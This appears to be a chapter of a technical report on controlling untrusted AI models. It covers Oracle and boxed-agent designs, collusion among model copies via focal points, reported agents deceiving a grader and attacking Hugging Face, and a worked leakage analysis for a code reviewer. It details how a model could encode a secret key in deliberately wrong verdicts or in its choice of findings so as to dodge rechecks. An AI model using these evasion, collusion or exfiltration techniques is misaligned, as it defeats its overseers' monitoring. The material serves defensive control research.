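Restricting answers doesn't remove a model's reasons for misusing them. The two Oracles proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke are meant to do that. The counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Its reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity it has to predict, *o* is its prediction, and *I* is 1 if nobody reads the prediction and 0 if somebody does. *S* is a scoring rule that rewards accuracy, such as −(*F* − *o*)². The Oracle earns the most, on average, by predicting the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the prediction.

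Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its usual profit if nobody read the prediction. If people read it, the company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that usually earned 6 would earn 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read.

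An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published predictions would score highest by predicting 10.5 for this company, because publishing that figure would make it come true. The counterfactual Oracle has no incentive to do this, but its answers are less accurate when people use them.

The design requires questions precise enough for an automatic system to score, and a scoring system that the Oracle can't manipulate. If nobody reads an answer, the operator also can't ask another Oracle the same question, because the first Oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

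Training is also slow. If one answer in 100 goes unread, the operator has to ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later design that avoids discarding real answers by having the system plan its answer in an imagined world where nobody reads it. The designers must be able to specify the planning process directly, which an ordinary language model doesn't allow.

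The low-bandwidth Oracle earns rewards for answers that people read. Even if it can only choose from a list of harmless answers, it must maximize only the reward for its current answer to be safe. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

Using several Oracles creates the same risk. Suppose designers think any five-bit message is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs ten bits. They could ask two Oracles for five bits each. But if nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that the operator can divide into parts and check one part at a time.

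### Ending the reward before the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent that can have long conversations with a human operator but has no reason to seek power outside the sealed room where they talk. The agent runs on a computer in the room. The operator exchanges text with it and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

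The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards for that episode are final. It therefore has no reason to persuade the operator to do something outside on its behalf.

The agent receives feedback from the operator, who can respond throughout an episode and can start the next one by reporting what happened outside. The agent also learns from all its past episodes. The safety argument relies on the agent not caring about future rewards, so it offers no protection against a model that cares about them.

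Even an agent that cares only about the current episode could misunderstand where its reward comes from. It might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after leaving the room. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent can't rule this out from experience. Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent favour explanations that need less memory to simulate an episode. They assume that an accurate explanation needs more memory if it includes the agent's influence on the outside world as well as events in the room.

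Cohen and colleagues prove that if the agent prefers such explanations strongly enough, it will very probably end up with no reason to influence the outside world. The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that the agent considers the true explanation from the start. It does not cover the agent's early behaviour, for which they offer only an informal argument. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run.

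Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. They think this is not dangerous, because operators can learn from faulty answers and ask the agent to criticise new proposals. That seems too optimistic for some tasks. A convincing but faulty design for a power station could kill people even if the agent had no interest in what happened outside.

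They also worry that the agent could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They reply that the agent could act only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This defence works only if the operator recognises which actions would serve the agent.

### A coding agent that needs error messages

A coding agent relies on test results and error messages, so it would lose much of its value without any feedback.

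The low-bandwidth Oracle is a poor template for this work. Even if the agent had to choose each command from a list of 32, a session of 50 commands could carry 250 bits. Nobody could check every possible sequence, and a command that is safe alone may be dangerous when it follows another.

The counterfactual Oracle fits somewhat better, because a program can test code that no person will read and then delete it. But the tests have to run the code, which gives the agent a chance to attack the system that scores it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents devoted much of their effort to trying to deceive a grader that did not exist. Code can also pass every test and still contain a deliberate flaw.

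The boxed agent is the closest match, since it can receive any amount of feedback before its answer leaves the room. A sealed test environment could serve as the room, with code leaving only after the agent's score is final. But two of this design's assumptions did not hold for OpenAI's agents, because their environment was not sealed and some of them risked their own scores to help others. Rewarding a model separately for each task therefore doesn't guarantee that it will optimize only for the current one.

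The distinction between feedback inside and outside the room is still useful. An operator can let the agent see compiler errors and test results for its current task, but withhold reviewers' comments, later bug reports and news of whether anyone used the code. The agent can then correct ordinary mistakes without learning whether an earlier act of sabotage succeeded.

The software's change history may show the agent which of its earlier changes reviewers accepted. Removing the history helps, but the agent may still recognise its own code in the current files. For sensitive projects, the operator could have a person or a trusted model do any later work on code the agent wrote.

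Messages about blocked actions need similar care. CaMeLoT gives its planner the reason a plan failed, and FIDES notifies its planner when an action violates a policy. This feedback helps an honest model recover, but a hostile model can use it to learn how to satisfy the checks. Suppose a guard checks ten yes-or-no properties and accepts only one combination. If it lists the properties that failed, a model can pass on its second attempt. If it only returns "rejected", a model that remembers its attempts needs about 512 on average, and one that guesses at random without memory needs 1,024. An operator should therefore give an untrusted model no explanation and only a few attempts, although this will also cause some honest work to fail.

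Error messages from ordinary tools can reveal file paths, machine names and dates, which may help a model work out where it is running. The operator could replace each message with only the type of error and the line number. But the drop in bug-fixing performance suggests that some errors are hard to fix without the full text. Where possible, it is better to remove identifying details from the test environment itself, so the model can read complete error messages without learning much about the outside world.

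## Coordination between copies that cannot communicate

Even if no copy of a model can see anything another copy wrote or did, the copies can still coordinate because they share weights. If one copy would approve a certain kind of flawed code, the others probably would too, as though they had agreed on it. Restricting channels can't prevent this, but it does rule out cooperation that requires messages.

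### Focal points

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can often coordinate without communicating if one option stands out. Two strangers who must meet in a city, but have not agreed where or when, might both go to the main railway station at noon. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. Focal points can be arbitrary. When pairs of people are offered a prize for naming the same side of a coin, most people say heads, although a pair would also win if both said tails.

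Copies of one model should be good at coordinating without communicating, since whatever stands out to one is likely to stand out to the rest. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons an option may stand out to a copy: the copy's own prompt and weights, and precedent, meaning what other copies have visibly done. Closing the channels between copies removes precedent but leaves the prompt and weights.

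### Rules, randomness and messages

Team decision theory studies groups whose members share a goal but not all their information. Jacob Marschak introduced it, according to *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023). Each member follows a decision rule, which gives an action for everything that member might observe. A human team can agree on its rules in advance, while copies of a model get theirs from training.

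A team may also have *shared randomness*, a random number that every member sees but that reveals nothing about the situation. Communication is different because it gives one member information about what another has observed or done.

Suppose two copies of a model must pick the same file out of ten without communicating. The files differ only in their positions in a list. If both copies see the list in the same order, they can succeed every time by picking the first file.

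If the operator shuffles each copy's list independently, the first file on one list could be anywhere on the other, so the copies succeed only one time in ten. Shared randomness doesn't help, because if both copies see the number seven and pick the seventh file, they still pick different files nine times in ten.

If the first copy can change the date on the file it picks, and the second copy can see the change, the change acts as a message and the copies succeed every time. The changed file could be in any of ten positions on the second copy's list, so the message carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

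| What the copies have | Chance of picking the same file |
|---|---|
| Lists in the same order | 100% |
| Independently shuffled lists | 10% |
| Shuffled lists and a shared random number | 10% |
| Shuffled lists and a one-bit signal that narrows the choice to five files | 20% |
| Shuffled lists and a signal of about 3.3 bits | 100% |

General results support these figures. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (Meshram, 2021) shows that randomness unrelated to the situation cannot improve a team's best expected result, while information about the situation can. *Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) proves that when chance determines one party's action, the channel must carry at least the mutual information between the two parties' actions, which here is log₂ 10 bits per choice, averaged over many choices. A single choice would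 take four yes-or-no signals, because three can distinguish only eight files.

Shared randomness becomes useful to the copies when someone is working against them. Suppose the lists are in the same order again, and the operator has time to inspect one file. If the copies always pick the first file, an operator who learns this will catch them every time. If they use a shared random number to choose, they still pick the same file, but the operator finds it only one time in ten. Cuff and colleagues mention that a time stamp can supply the shared randomness, so an operator who relies on spot checks should leave dates and batch numbers out of the input when the work doesn't need them.

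### What copies can and cannot do in silence

The most worrying thing copies can do without messages is act on a condition fixed in their shared weights. For example, they might behave well until the input mentions a certain event. Every copy that sees the event mentioned would then change its behaviour at about the same time. Monitoring the channels between copies would not reveal this, because the copies never exchange anything.

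Copies can't pool what they have separately observed, because each copy's actions can depend only on its own input. If one copy has seen only the first half of a password and another has seen only the second half, neither can enter the whole password.

Copies also have trouble dividing work. Suppose there are ten files to search and each of ten copies has time for one. If the copies all follow the same fixed rule on the same input, they all search the same file. If each picks at random, they search about 6.5 different files on average. But if the operator's software gives each copy a different number in its input, such as "worker 4 of 10", they can cover all ten. Operators should keep such numbers out of the input too.

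The usual result that a team gains nothing from randomness assumes each member can follow a different rule. Identical copies with identical input can't, so they are an exception. Meshram cites earlier work showing that the best strategy for a symmetric team may be random.

Finally, copies can't tell each other about discoveries the way OpenAI's agents did on their message board, so each copy has to make the discovery itself. If each of 100 copies has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one will find it, but on average only one copy will be able to use it.

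### How well models coordinate in experiments

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner's answer or avoid matching it. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

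| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Two random letters would match one time in 26, or about 4%. The models chose the number 1 about 6% of the time when they only had to name a positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match a partner, so they were doing more than repeating their usual answers. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed the results by only about two percentage points.

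The copies were bad at choosing different answers from each other. They could have done better, since they matched only 12% of the time when the researchers had each model list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on copies being unable to choose different answers.

Copies also do well in games with explicit payoffs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games against copies of themselves. Each game had between two and ten actions, and the copies could not exchange messages. Each model was told that its partner was the same model. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

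Each result was scored against a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A score of 0 meant the copies did as well as in the worst equilibrium where both followed the same strategy. The best possible joint result scored 1 and the worst scored −1. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in the game that rewarded the copies for choosing different actions. The number of available actions had little effect on the scores.

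Larger groups did much worse. In games with two teams and three possible actions, nearly all the scores were below or close to 0. But Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so these results are weak evidence of what a large group of frontier models could do.

Successful coordination also depends on whether the models find the right options obvious. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in earlier experiments. When the task was to choose the same answer as a partner, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where matching often depended on culture. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and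 then picked the first option on a shuffled list.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) shows that even an open channel may be useless if the parties don't agree on what a signal means. In one of the paper's games, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can turn on a light for the second player, who has to guess the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can instead give up 5 points to let the second see the animal. Gemini 3 Pro treated turning the light on as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog.

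Copies of Gemini 3 Pro communicated successfully in this game, but sharing weights did not always help. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed to coordinate with copies of themselves in seven of nine games. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with a copy, it became overconfident. Its rate of paying for the safe option as first player fell from about 75% to about 5%, although its copies had no consistent code for the light.

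Newer models are much better at finding compatible strategies. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), models had up to two hours to write and test a program for playing a cooperative game. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs that had used differently worded instructions. In one version of the card game Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.5 points when playing with themselves and 7.3 with each other. Programs that learned by playing with themselves, a standard training method, fell from 7.5 to 1.6. Programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also worked well together.

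This result overstates what copies could do in complete isolation, because the players could see each other's moves and adapt. The researchers also asked for programs that would work with unfamiliar partners, so the experiment measured ability rather than a tendency to collude.

Tan and colleagues came closer to measuring that tendency. Across five models, copies that had not been told about each other broke a rule against sharing answers in 17% of opportunities in groups of two and 56% in groups of 128. Earlier studies tested whether separate runs of a model can settle on the same plan against oversight, but they used only one or two copies.

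### Shuffling, varied wording and different models

Shuffling works well when the options differ only in position, but less well on real files, which also have names, sizes and contents. Copies that receive the same files in different orders can still choose the file whose name comes first alphabetically. An operator could give each copy its own random file names and translate them back afterwards, but the contents would still provide focal points.

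Varying the wording of instructions is less reliable. Translation can break a coordination rule based on alphabetical order. Hayler and colleagues note that "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. But varied wording did not stop the programs in Chirra and colleagues' experiment from working together. Ballestero and colleagues tested two other changes, giving each copy a different human persona and making its output more random. Both made the copies behave more like people, but neither removed their advantage over people at matching.

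Using different models usually has a larger effect. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, copies could find each other only by independently choosing the same label. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B would do so 64% of the time, two copies of Qwen3-8B 30% of the time, and one copy of each 5.4% of the time. Groups that mixed the two models also broke the rule less often than the results for each model alone would suggest. This protection may weaken as models improve, because the strongest models in Chirra and colleagues' tests tended to work best with one another.

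All of these measures involve a trade-off, because systems that are less alike find it harder to match but easier to choose differently. Pairing different models lowered their success at matching from 72% to 52%, but raised their success at choosing differently from 73% to 92%. The operator should mix models if the main danger is many copies making the same harmful choice. But if the danger is a wide search for weaknesses, copies of one model may waste more effort repeating each other's work.

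### Drexler's case against collusion

Some researchers think operators can use many untrusted systems safely by having them check each other. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that collusion among question-answering systems "can readily be avoided", even if they are superintelligent. He argues that collusion is hard to establish and that designers control many of the conditions that affect it, such as how many systems there are, how much they differ and whether they can communicate. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler adapts the argument and asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI.

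Using more systems raises the chance that a harmful plan is reported only if the systems decide independently. Suppose 20 systems each have a 10% chance of reporting the plan. If they decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will report it. If they are copies that all decide alike, the chance is still 10%.

METR found that none of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human. If each had even a 1% independent chance of raising the alarm, the chance of all 700 staying silent would be about one in 1,100. So either the agents were extremely unlikely to report each other, or their decisions were far from independent. The agents could talk to each other on a message board, and Drexler's conditions would limit such communication. But they also shared most of their weights and much of their situation, which closing the board would not have changed.

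Rewarding a system for exposing the others is meant to break up collusion, but it may not work on copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. A player who expects an identical copy to reach the same decision may cooperate anyway, because if it betrays, the copy probably will too. In the tests by Sinishaw and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna and most of the smaller models scored clearly above 0 in this game, meaning they cooperated more than self-interest alone predicts, even though the researchers had told each model to maximise its own reward. However, the tests did not include a comparison in which models faced a stranger, so the models may tend to cooperate with any player.

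Critics also object that arguments about typical groups can't rule out collusion in a particular one, because some possible superintelligent systems would cooperate with each other and some would not. This is true but doesn't show that collusion is likely. Drexler's case is strongest for a large group of varied systems with narrow tasks and no contact, and much weaker for two powerful systems that can talk freely, such as a pair debating in front of a human judge.

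Most of these objections apply to copies of one model, so copies are poorly suited to testing Drexler's proposal or carrying it out. Different models are better suited but not fully independent. Ballestero and colleagues cite research showing that when different models get a question wrong, their wrong answers are highly correlated.

An operator who wants one model to check another can plant flaws in test cases and measure how often both models miss the same ones. If each model misses 10% of the flaws and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same flaw in about 1% of cases. If they both miss the same 8%, the second model adds very little protection. This test covers only ordinary mistakes, since a model that recognised the planted flaws could report them and still let a real one through.

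## Weighing leakage against usefulness: a worked assessment

Every restriction takes something away from the model's work, so an operator has to compare what it prevents with what it costs. The comparison can follow eight steps:

1. Name the harm, including who would learn or do what.
2. Find the flow of information that the harm needs.
3. Close that flow, or narrow it if the work depends on it.
4. Calculate the most information that could still get through.
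5. Test the restricted system with a sender and a receiver that are trying to beat it.
6. Measure how well the model still does its job.
7. Decide whether to use the model, and under which restriction.
8. Write down what would reopen the decision.

The assessment starts by identifying the possible harm, because the number of bits leaked is hard to interpret without it. A thousand bits is a trivial share of a customer database but almost four times the length of a 256-bit encryption key.

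### The code reviewer

Suppose an untrusted model reviews 1,000 code files a day for a company that publishes the results. Each file comes with a configuration file that contains a 256-bit encryption key for the company's backups. An outsider could learn the key, or the model could approve a change with a deliberate flaw.

The key can leak only if a call has seen it and an outsider can read the answer. Taking the key out of the configuration file would stop this leak with almost no downside, so the operator should try that first. If the key were in only one of the 1,000 files, the operator could review each file in a separate call without memory, which sacrifices little usefulness when the files are unrelated. Only one call a day would then see the key. That call could leak one bit of the key in a verdict, or perhaps the whole key in a written review.

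The rest of the example assumes the key has to stay, so every call can see it. The operator releases answers at fixed times and in a fixed order, and publishes a missing answer as a rejection. Timing, order and silence then carry no extra information, so the answers are the remaining channel.

### What each design could send

The operator is considering three forms of answer. The first is a verdict, "approve" or "reject". The second is one finding per file, which combines one of four severities, one of 16 categories and one of 4,096 line positions. That gives 4 × 16 × 4,096 = 262,144 possible findings, or 18 bits per file, and allowing "no finding" adds almost nothing. The third is a free-text review.

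The capacity of free text has to be estimated. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports that reviews by Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 451 tokens. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing model-written technical text to about a tenth of its raw size, or roughly 1.5 bits per token. This is a rough measure of how much choice ordinary text contains, so a model might hide about 675 bits in a typical review. It could hide more if its readers accept unusual wording.

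| Design | Most bits per file | Most bits per day | Files needed to send the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 | 1,000 | 256 |
| One finding | 18 | 18,000 | 15 |
| Free text | About 675 (estimated) | About 675,000 (estimated) | 1 |

None of the designs keeps the key safe for a whole day, but the operator can replace the key before too much of it leaks. After 128 verdicts, an outsider would still have to guess 128 bits, which is infeasible. If reviews arrive at a steady rate, the operator would need a new key about every three hours with verdicts and about every ten minutes with findings. With free text, a single review could leak the key.

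### Why wrong verdicts can give the model away

Each verdict has a right answer, so the model can't use verdicts to send an arbitrary message without getting some of them wrong. If each verdict carries one bit of the key, the bit will match the right answer about half the time, so sending 256 bits makes about 128 verdicts wrong.

Suppose a trusted reviewer independently rechecks a random 5% of files, chosen after the model has answered. The chance that the recheck includes none of the wrong verdicts is

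0.95¹²⁸ ≈ 0.0014, or about 0.14%.

The model can send information with fewer mistakes if the recipient can predict the honest verdicts, perhaps by running a copy of the model. It can then get one verdict wrong in each group of 16 files, and the position of the mistake, a number from 1 to 16, conveys four bits. Removing the model's memory between calls does not prevent this if the files are numbered, because the model can work out in each call whether that file is the one to get wrong.

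| What the model does | Files used | Wrong verdicts | Chance that a 5% recheck includes none | Chance with a 10% recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one key bit in each verdict | 256 | 128 | 0.14% | 0.0001% |
| Makes one mistake per 16 files | 1,024 | 64 | 3.8% | 0.12% |
| Makes one mistake per 256 files | 8,192 | 32 | 19% | 3.4% |
| Approves one flawed change and sends no message | 1 | 1 | 95% | 90% |

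The slower codes are harder to catch, but the code that makes one mistake per 256 files needs more than eight days, so replacing the key daily would defeat it. Rechecking usually misses a single wrong approval, so it does little against the last row, where one bit is enough for sabotage.

The model's ordinary mistakes make the calculation less reassuring because they can hide deliberate ones. If the model normally gets 10% of verdicts wrong, an operator who rechecks 50 files will find about five mistakes on an ordinary day. The operator might set an alarm to go off at 11 mistakes, which would cause a false alarm on fewer than 1% of ordinary days. On a day when the model sent the whole key one bit at a time, the operator would find about ten mistakes, and the alarm would go off only about 43% of the time. With 200 rechecked files and an alarm at 31 mistakes, it would go off more than 95% of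 the time.

Findings are harder to audit because several answers can be right. If a file has four real defects, the model can encode two bits in its choice of which one to report. If each defect covers eight lines, it can encode three more in its choice of line. At five bits per file, the model could send the key in 52 findings, all of them true, so a reviewer who checked every one would find nothing wrong. The operator can remove most of this freedom by requiring the model to report the first line of the most serious defect, and to break ties by choosing the defect nearest the top of the file. A rule like this wouldn't work for free text, which allows too many acceptable answers.

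### Testing with a sender and a receiver

The calculation covers only the channels the operator has listed. To look for others, a test team can put a random dummy key in the input and write a sender that tries to transmit it through the restricted system. A receiver that sees only what an outsider would see then tries to recover the key. The team should know how the defence works and revise its method after each failure.

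If the receiver reliably recovers more information than the calculation allows, the operator has missed a channel. Recovering less does not prove that the system is safe, because a better sender might get more through. The untrusted model might deliberately fail the test, so the team should also use ordinary programs as senders.

Metere warns against calculating the leak from the receiver's accuracy alone. A receiver that guesses will rarely be right exactly half the time, so this method gives a small leak even when there is none. Mutual information, corrected for sample size, avoids this error. Metere also recommends adding ways of hiding information that suit the kind of work. For the code reviewer, these should include choosing which true findings to report and deliberately placing mistakes.

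### What a fixed format costs

Operators can enforce a fixed format with *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any token that would break the format. Estimates of the resulting loss in accuracy vary between studies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the effect of asking for JSON, a common structured format, from the effect of enforcing it. The effect of asking ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

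*The Format Tax* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with most of the loss arising before enforcement. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a proof that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. The effect on a new model is therefore hard to predict, so the operator has to measure it.

One known cause of the loss is a strict format that leaves the model no room to reason before it answers. An operator can let the model reason freely but release only its verdict. The reasoning leaks no additional information if no outsider or later model call can read it. A monitor can still keep a copy.

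Enforcement can also be slow. In tests on small models, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a method that improved the prompt. But the verdict design doesn't need constrained decoding, because a separate program can check a single word almost instantly.

### What readers lose without the explanation

Limiting a reviewer to verdicts does not necessarily make them worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models gave a yes-or-no verdict by itself, with an explanation, or with an explanation and a proposed repair.

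For GPT-4o, asking for more text mostly led to more rejections. On one of the three sets of tasks, when it gave only a verdict, it approved 2.4% of faulty programs and rejected 26% of correct ones. When it also had to explain, it approved no faulty programs but rejected 59% of correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results changed much less. Averaged over the three sets, with correct and faulty programs counting equally, it was right about 77% of the time with or without an explanation, and 74% of the time when it also had to propose a repair.

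The explanation may still help whoever has to fix the code. *FeedbackEval* (2025) tested how often five models could repair faulty code after one round of feedback. They succeeded 53.1% of the time when told only that the code was wrong, and 57.9% when shown test results. Advice written by another model raised the rate to 62.9% if that model had seen the correct solution. If it had not, the rate was 48.8%, lower than with no advice. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the study and again found test results most useful in Python, but in Java it found no significant advantage over saying only that the code was wrong.

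Both studies used older models, and the advice came from GPT-4o-mini, a weak model. A strong untrusted reviewer would probably write better advice, but its explanations would still need checking. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found that about 60% of correct verdicts on security flaws came with invented or unverifiable claims.

A trusted model could write the explanation after the untrusted one supplies the verdict or finding. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) suggests that even a small model can do this well. In a manual evaluation, 93.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations received full marks.

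### What rewriting, verification and delay cost

If the operator wants free text, a trusted model can rewrite it, which takes another model call for every review. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its solutions to mathematics problems as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but their compressed size was about half as large because the remaining text was denser. Shortening a review to a quarter of its length may therefore leave half of its capacity to carry information. Choosing the most compressible of several answers changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. The study did not test whether a trusted rewriter would preserve everything a reader needs.

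In earlier work on re-running a model to verify its text, Rinberg and colleagues estimated that checking a short answer is three to five times as fast per token as writing it. Checking every review would therefore add about 20% to 33% to the compute time for generation, and checking 5% would add less than 2%.

Verification wouldn't catch a reviewer that chose to send the key. It would limit what tampered serving software could leak, but the remaining leak would still grow with the amount of text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts that leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 processors working at full capacity, this is 40 million bits per second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. Serving software that gives identical results on every run could reduce the leak further.

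Delay matters little for this job, since few reviews are urgent. Releasing the results every hour would delay the average review by half an hour. The same delay would be a much bigger problem for an interactive assistant. Fixed release times are worth the wait because, in Metere's tests, sending at a fixed pace closed the timing channel, while merely rounding the sending times left about a fifth of it open. Metere did not measure how much the delay annoyed users or slowed their work.

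### Task success against permitted bits

The table combines the leak limits with Jin and Chen's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the results from *FeedbackEval*. The estimates for findings assume that findings don't change verdict accuracy and that they help with repairs about as much as automatic code warnings (49%) or test results (58%).

| Bits per file | Correct verdicts | Successful repairs by another model |
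|---|---|---|
| 1 (verdict) | 77% (measured) | 53% (measured) |
| 18 (finding) | About 77% (estimated) | 49–58% (estimated) |
| About 675 (free text) | 74–77% (measured) | 49–63% (measured) |

The two measured columns come from different tasks and models, so they can't be combined into one score. They suggest that free text helps repairs more than verdicts do, but only if the advice is good. The operator should fill in the same table using the company's own code before deciding.

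An operator could also let a trusted model ask the untrusted one a few yes-or-no questions. In the experiment by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, Claude Haiku asked the stronger Claude Opus ten such questions and then revised its answer. On programming problems that Opus could solve but Haiku had failed, Haiku's revised answers were correct 37.9% of the time. The rate was 36.4% when Haiku answered its own questions, so almost all of the gain came from thinking again. The rate rose to 51.5% when Opus also chose the questions, but an untrusted model could hide messages in the questions it wrote.

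Opus also had access to the correct answers, so these results probably overstate how much ten bits from a stronger model would help. Asking 100 questions gave only small, inconsistent further gains.

Longer tasks need a leakage budget for the whole job. *Trident* (2026) adds one to an agent that, like CaMeL, separates planning from reading untrusted text. Software deducts bits from the budget for each typed answer, based on how many values it could take, and makes separate deductions for reports of whether actions succeeded. A machine-checked proof shows that, with everything else fixed, a budget of *b* bits lets an attacker choose among at most 2*ᵇ* courses of action. The bound should also hold if the reading model is hostile, because the planner receives nothing else from it. The bound does not cover free text that the planner passes on without reading.

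*Trident* tested the system on 45 tasks, nearly all of which required the agent to change its plan according to what the text said. With GPT-4.1 and no limit on bits, the agent completed 54.2% of tasks while under attack, whereas CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance, completed about 10%. Limiting each of the two budgets to 32 bits would have reduced the 54.2% to 49.0%. With three other models, the same limit would have lowered the completion rate by 8 to 15 percentage points. The effects of the limit are estimated from recorded runs, and an agent told its limit in advance might have planned to use fewer bits.

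An operator can set a limit by measuring how many bits successful runs need. In *Trident*, the limits that accommodated 95% of successful runs without attacks were 39 to 88 bits for answers and 10 to 23 bits for outcomes, depending on the model. These limits would have reduced task success under attack by only 1 to 5 points, but they would have stopped few additional attacks, because most of the protection came from hiding the text, restricting the agent's actions and asking a person to approve unusual ones. The system cost $0.10 to $0.24 per task, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an unprotected agent.

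### Spending the effort elsewhere

The operator could give the whole job to a weaker model that it has good reason to trust. Code review is a promising candidate because smaller models can be surprisingly good at it. Kumar and colleagues, one of whom works for a company that sells code review, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly outperformed the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about a third of the cost. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also found that Haiku 4.5 was among the best models at detecting defects over several rounds of review.

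The loss from using a weaker model is larger when the job is to write code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon with leading open-weight models. On one benchmark of secure web software, the two closed models succeeded 56% to 59% of the time and the open-weight models 40% to 52%. The operator also needs separate evidence that a weaker model is trustworthy, because being small or open-weight does not make it so.

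A cheap trusted model could also recheck far more files than people can. If a person needs 15 minutes per file, rechecking 50 files a day takes more than 12 hours of work. Kumar and colleagues measured a cost of $0.003 per review for Haiku, so a model at that price could recheck all 1,000 files for about $3. On an independent benchmark of real code changes, Haiku found 41% of the problems that people had identified. A reviewer that good would catch a typical wrong approval far more often than a person who rechecked 5% of files perfectly.

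A saboteur would choose flaws that the trusted model tends to miss, so 41% is optimistic. About two-thirds of Haiku's warnings were also false, and somebody would have to sort through them. Tests with planted bugs can be especially misleading. Haiku scored 0.847 out of 1 on planted bugs but only 0.066 on real changes in the study's own data. The score on real changes may be too low, because the researchers inferred the bugs' locations from the lines programmers had changed, but the operator should still test on real changes.

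If the main danger is a leak, monitoring free text would be a worse use of the money, because a well-hidden message can look exactly like an ordinary review. Human approval works better for actions, which a person can inspect, but it takes a lot of attention. *Trident* reports about one approval request per task, and at most 9% of the requests on its main benchmark showed a harmful action. At that rate, 1,000 tasks a day would require about 1,000 human decisions.

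### Deciding, and when to decide again

The operator should first test the trusted model alone. If it finds nearly as many real defects as the untrusted one, there is little reason to accept the risk. If the untrusted model is clearly better, the operator should use it, but only for verdicts while the key remains in its input, and should replace the key every three hours. The trusted model can write the explanations and recheck every file. Neither model's approval should be enough to release code that could do serious damage.

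Findings would become worth considering if the key were removed, the input contained no other valuable secret, and the extra detail helped programmers fix defects. Free text would still be hard to justify, since a trusted model can probably explain most findings well enough.

The operator should record these conclusions together with the events that would reopen them:

- The developer updates the untrusted model, or the operator changes the software that runs it.
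- Someone adds a field, a category or a new kind of secret to the input or the answers.
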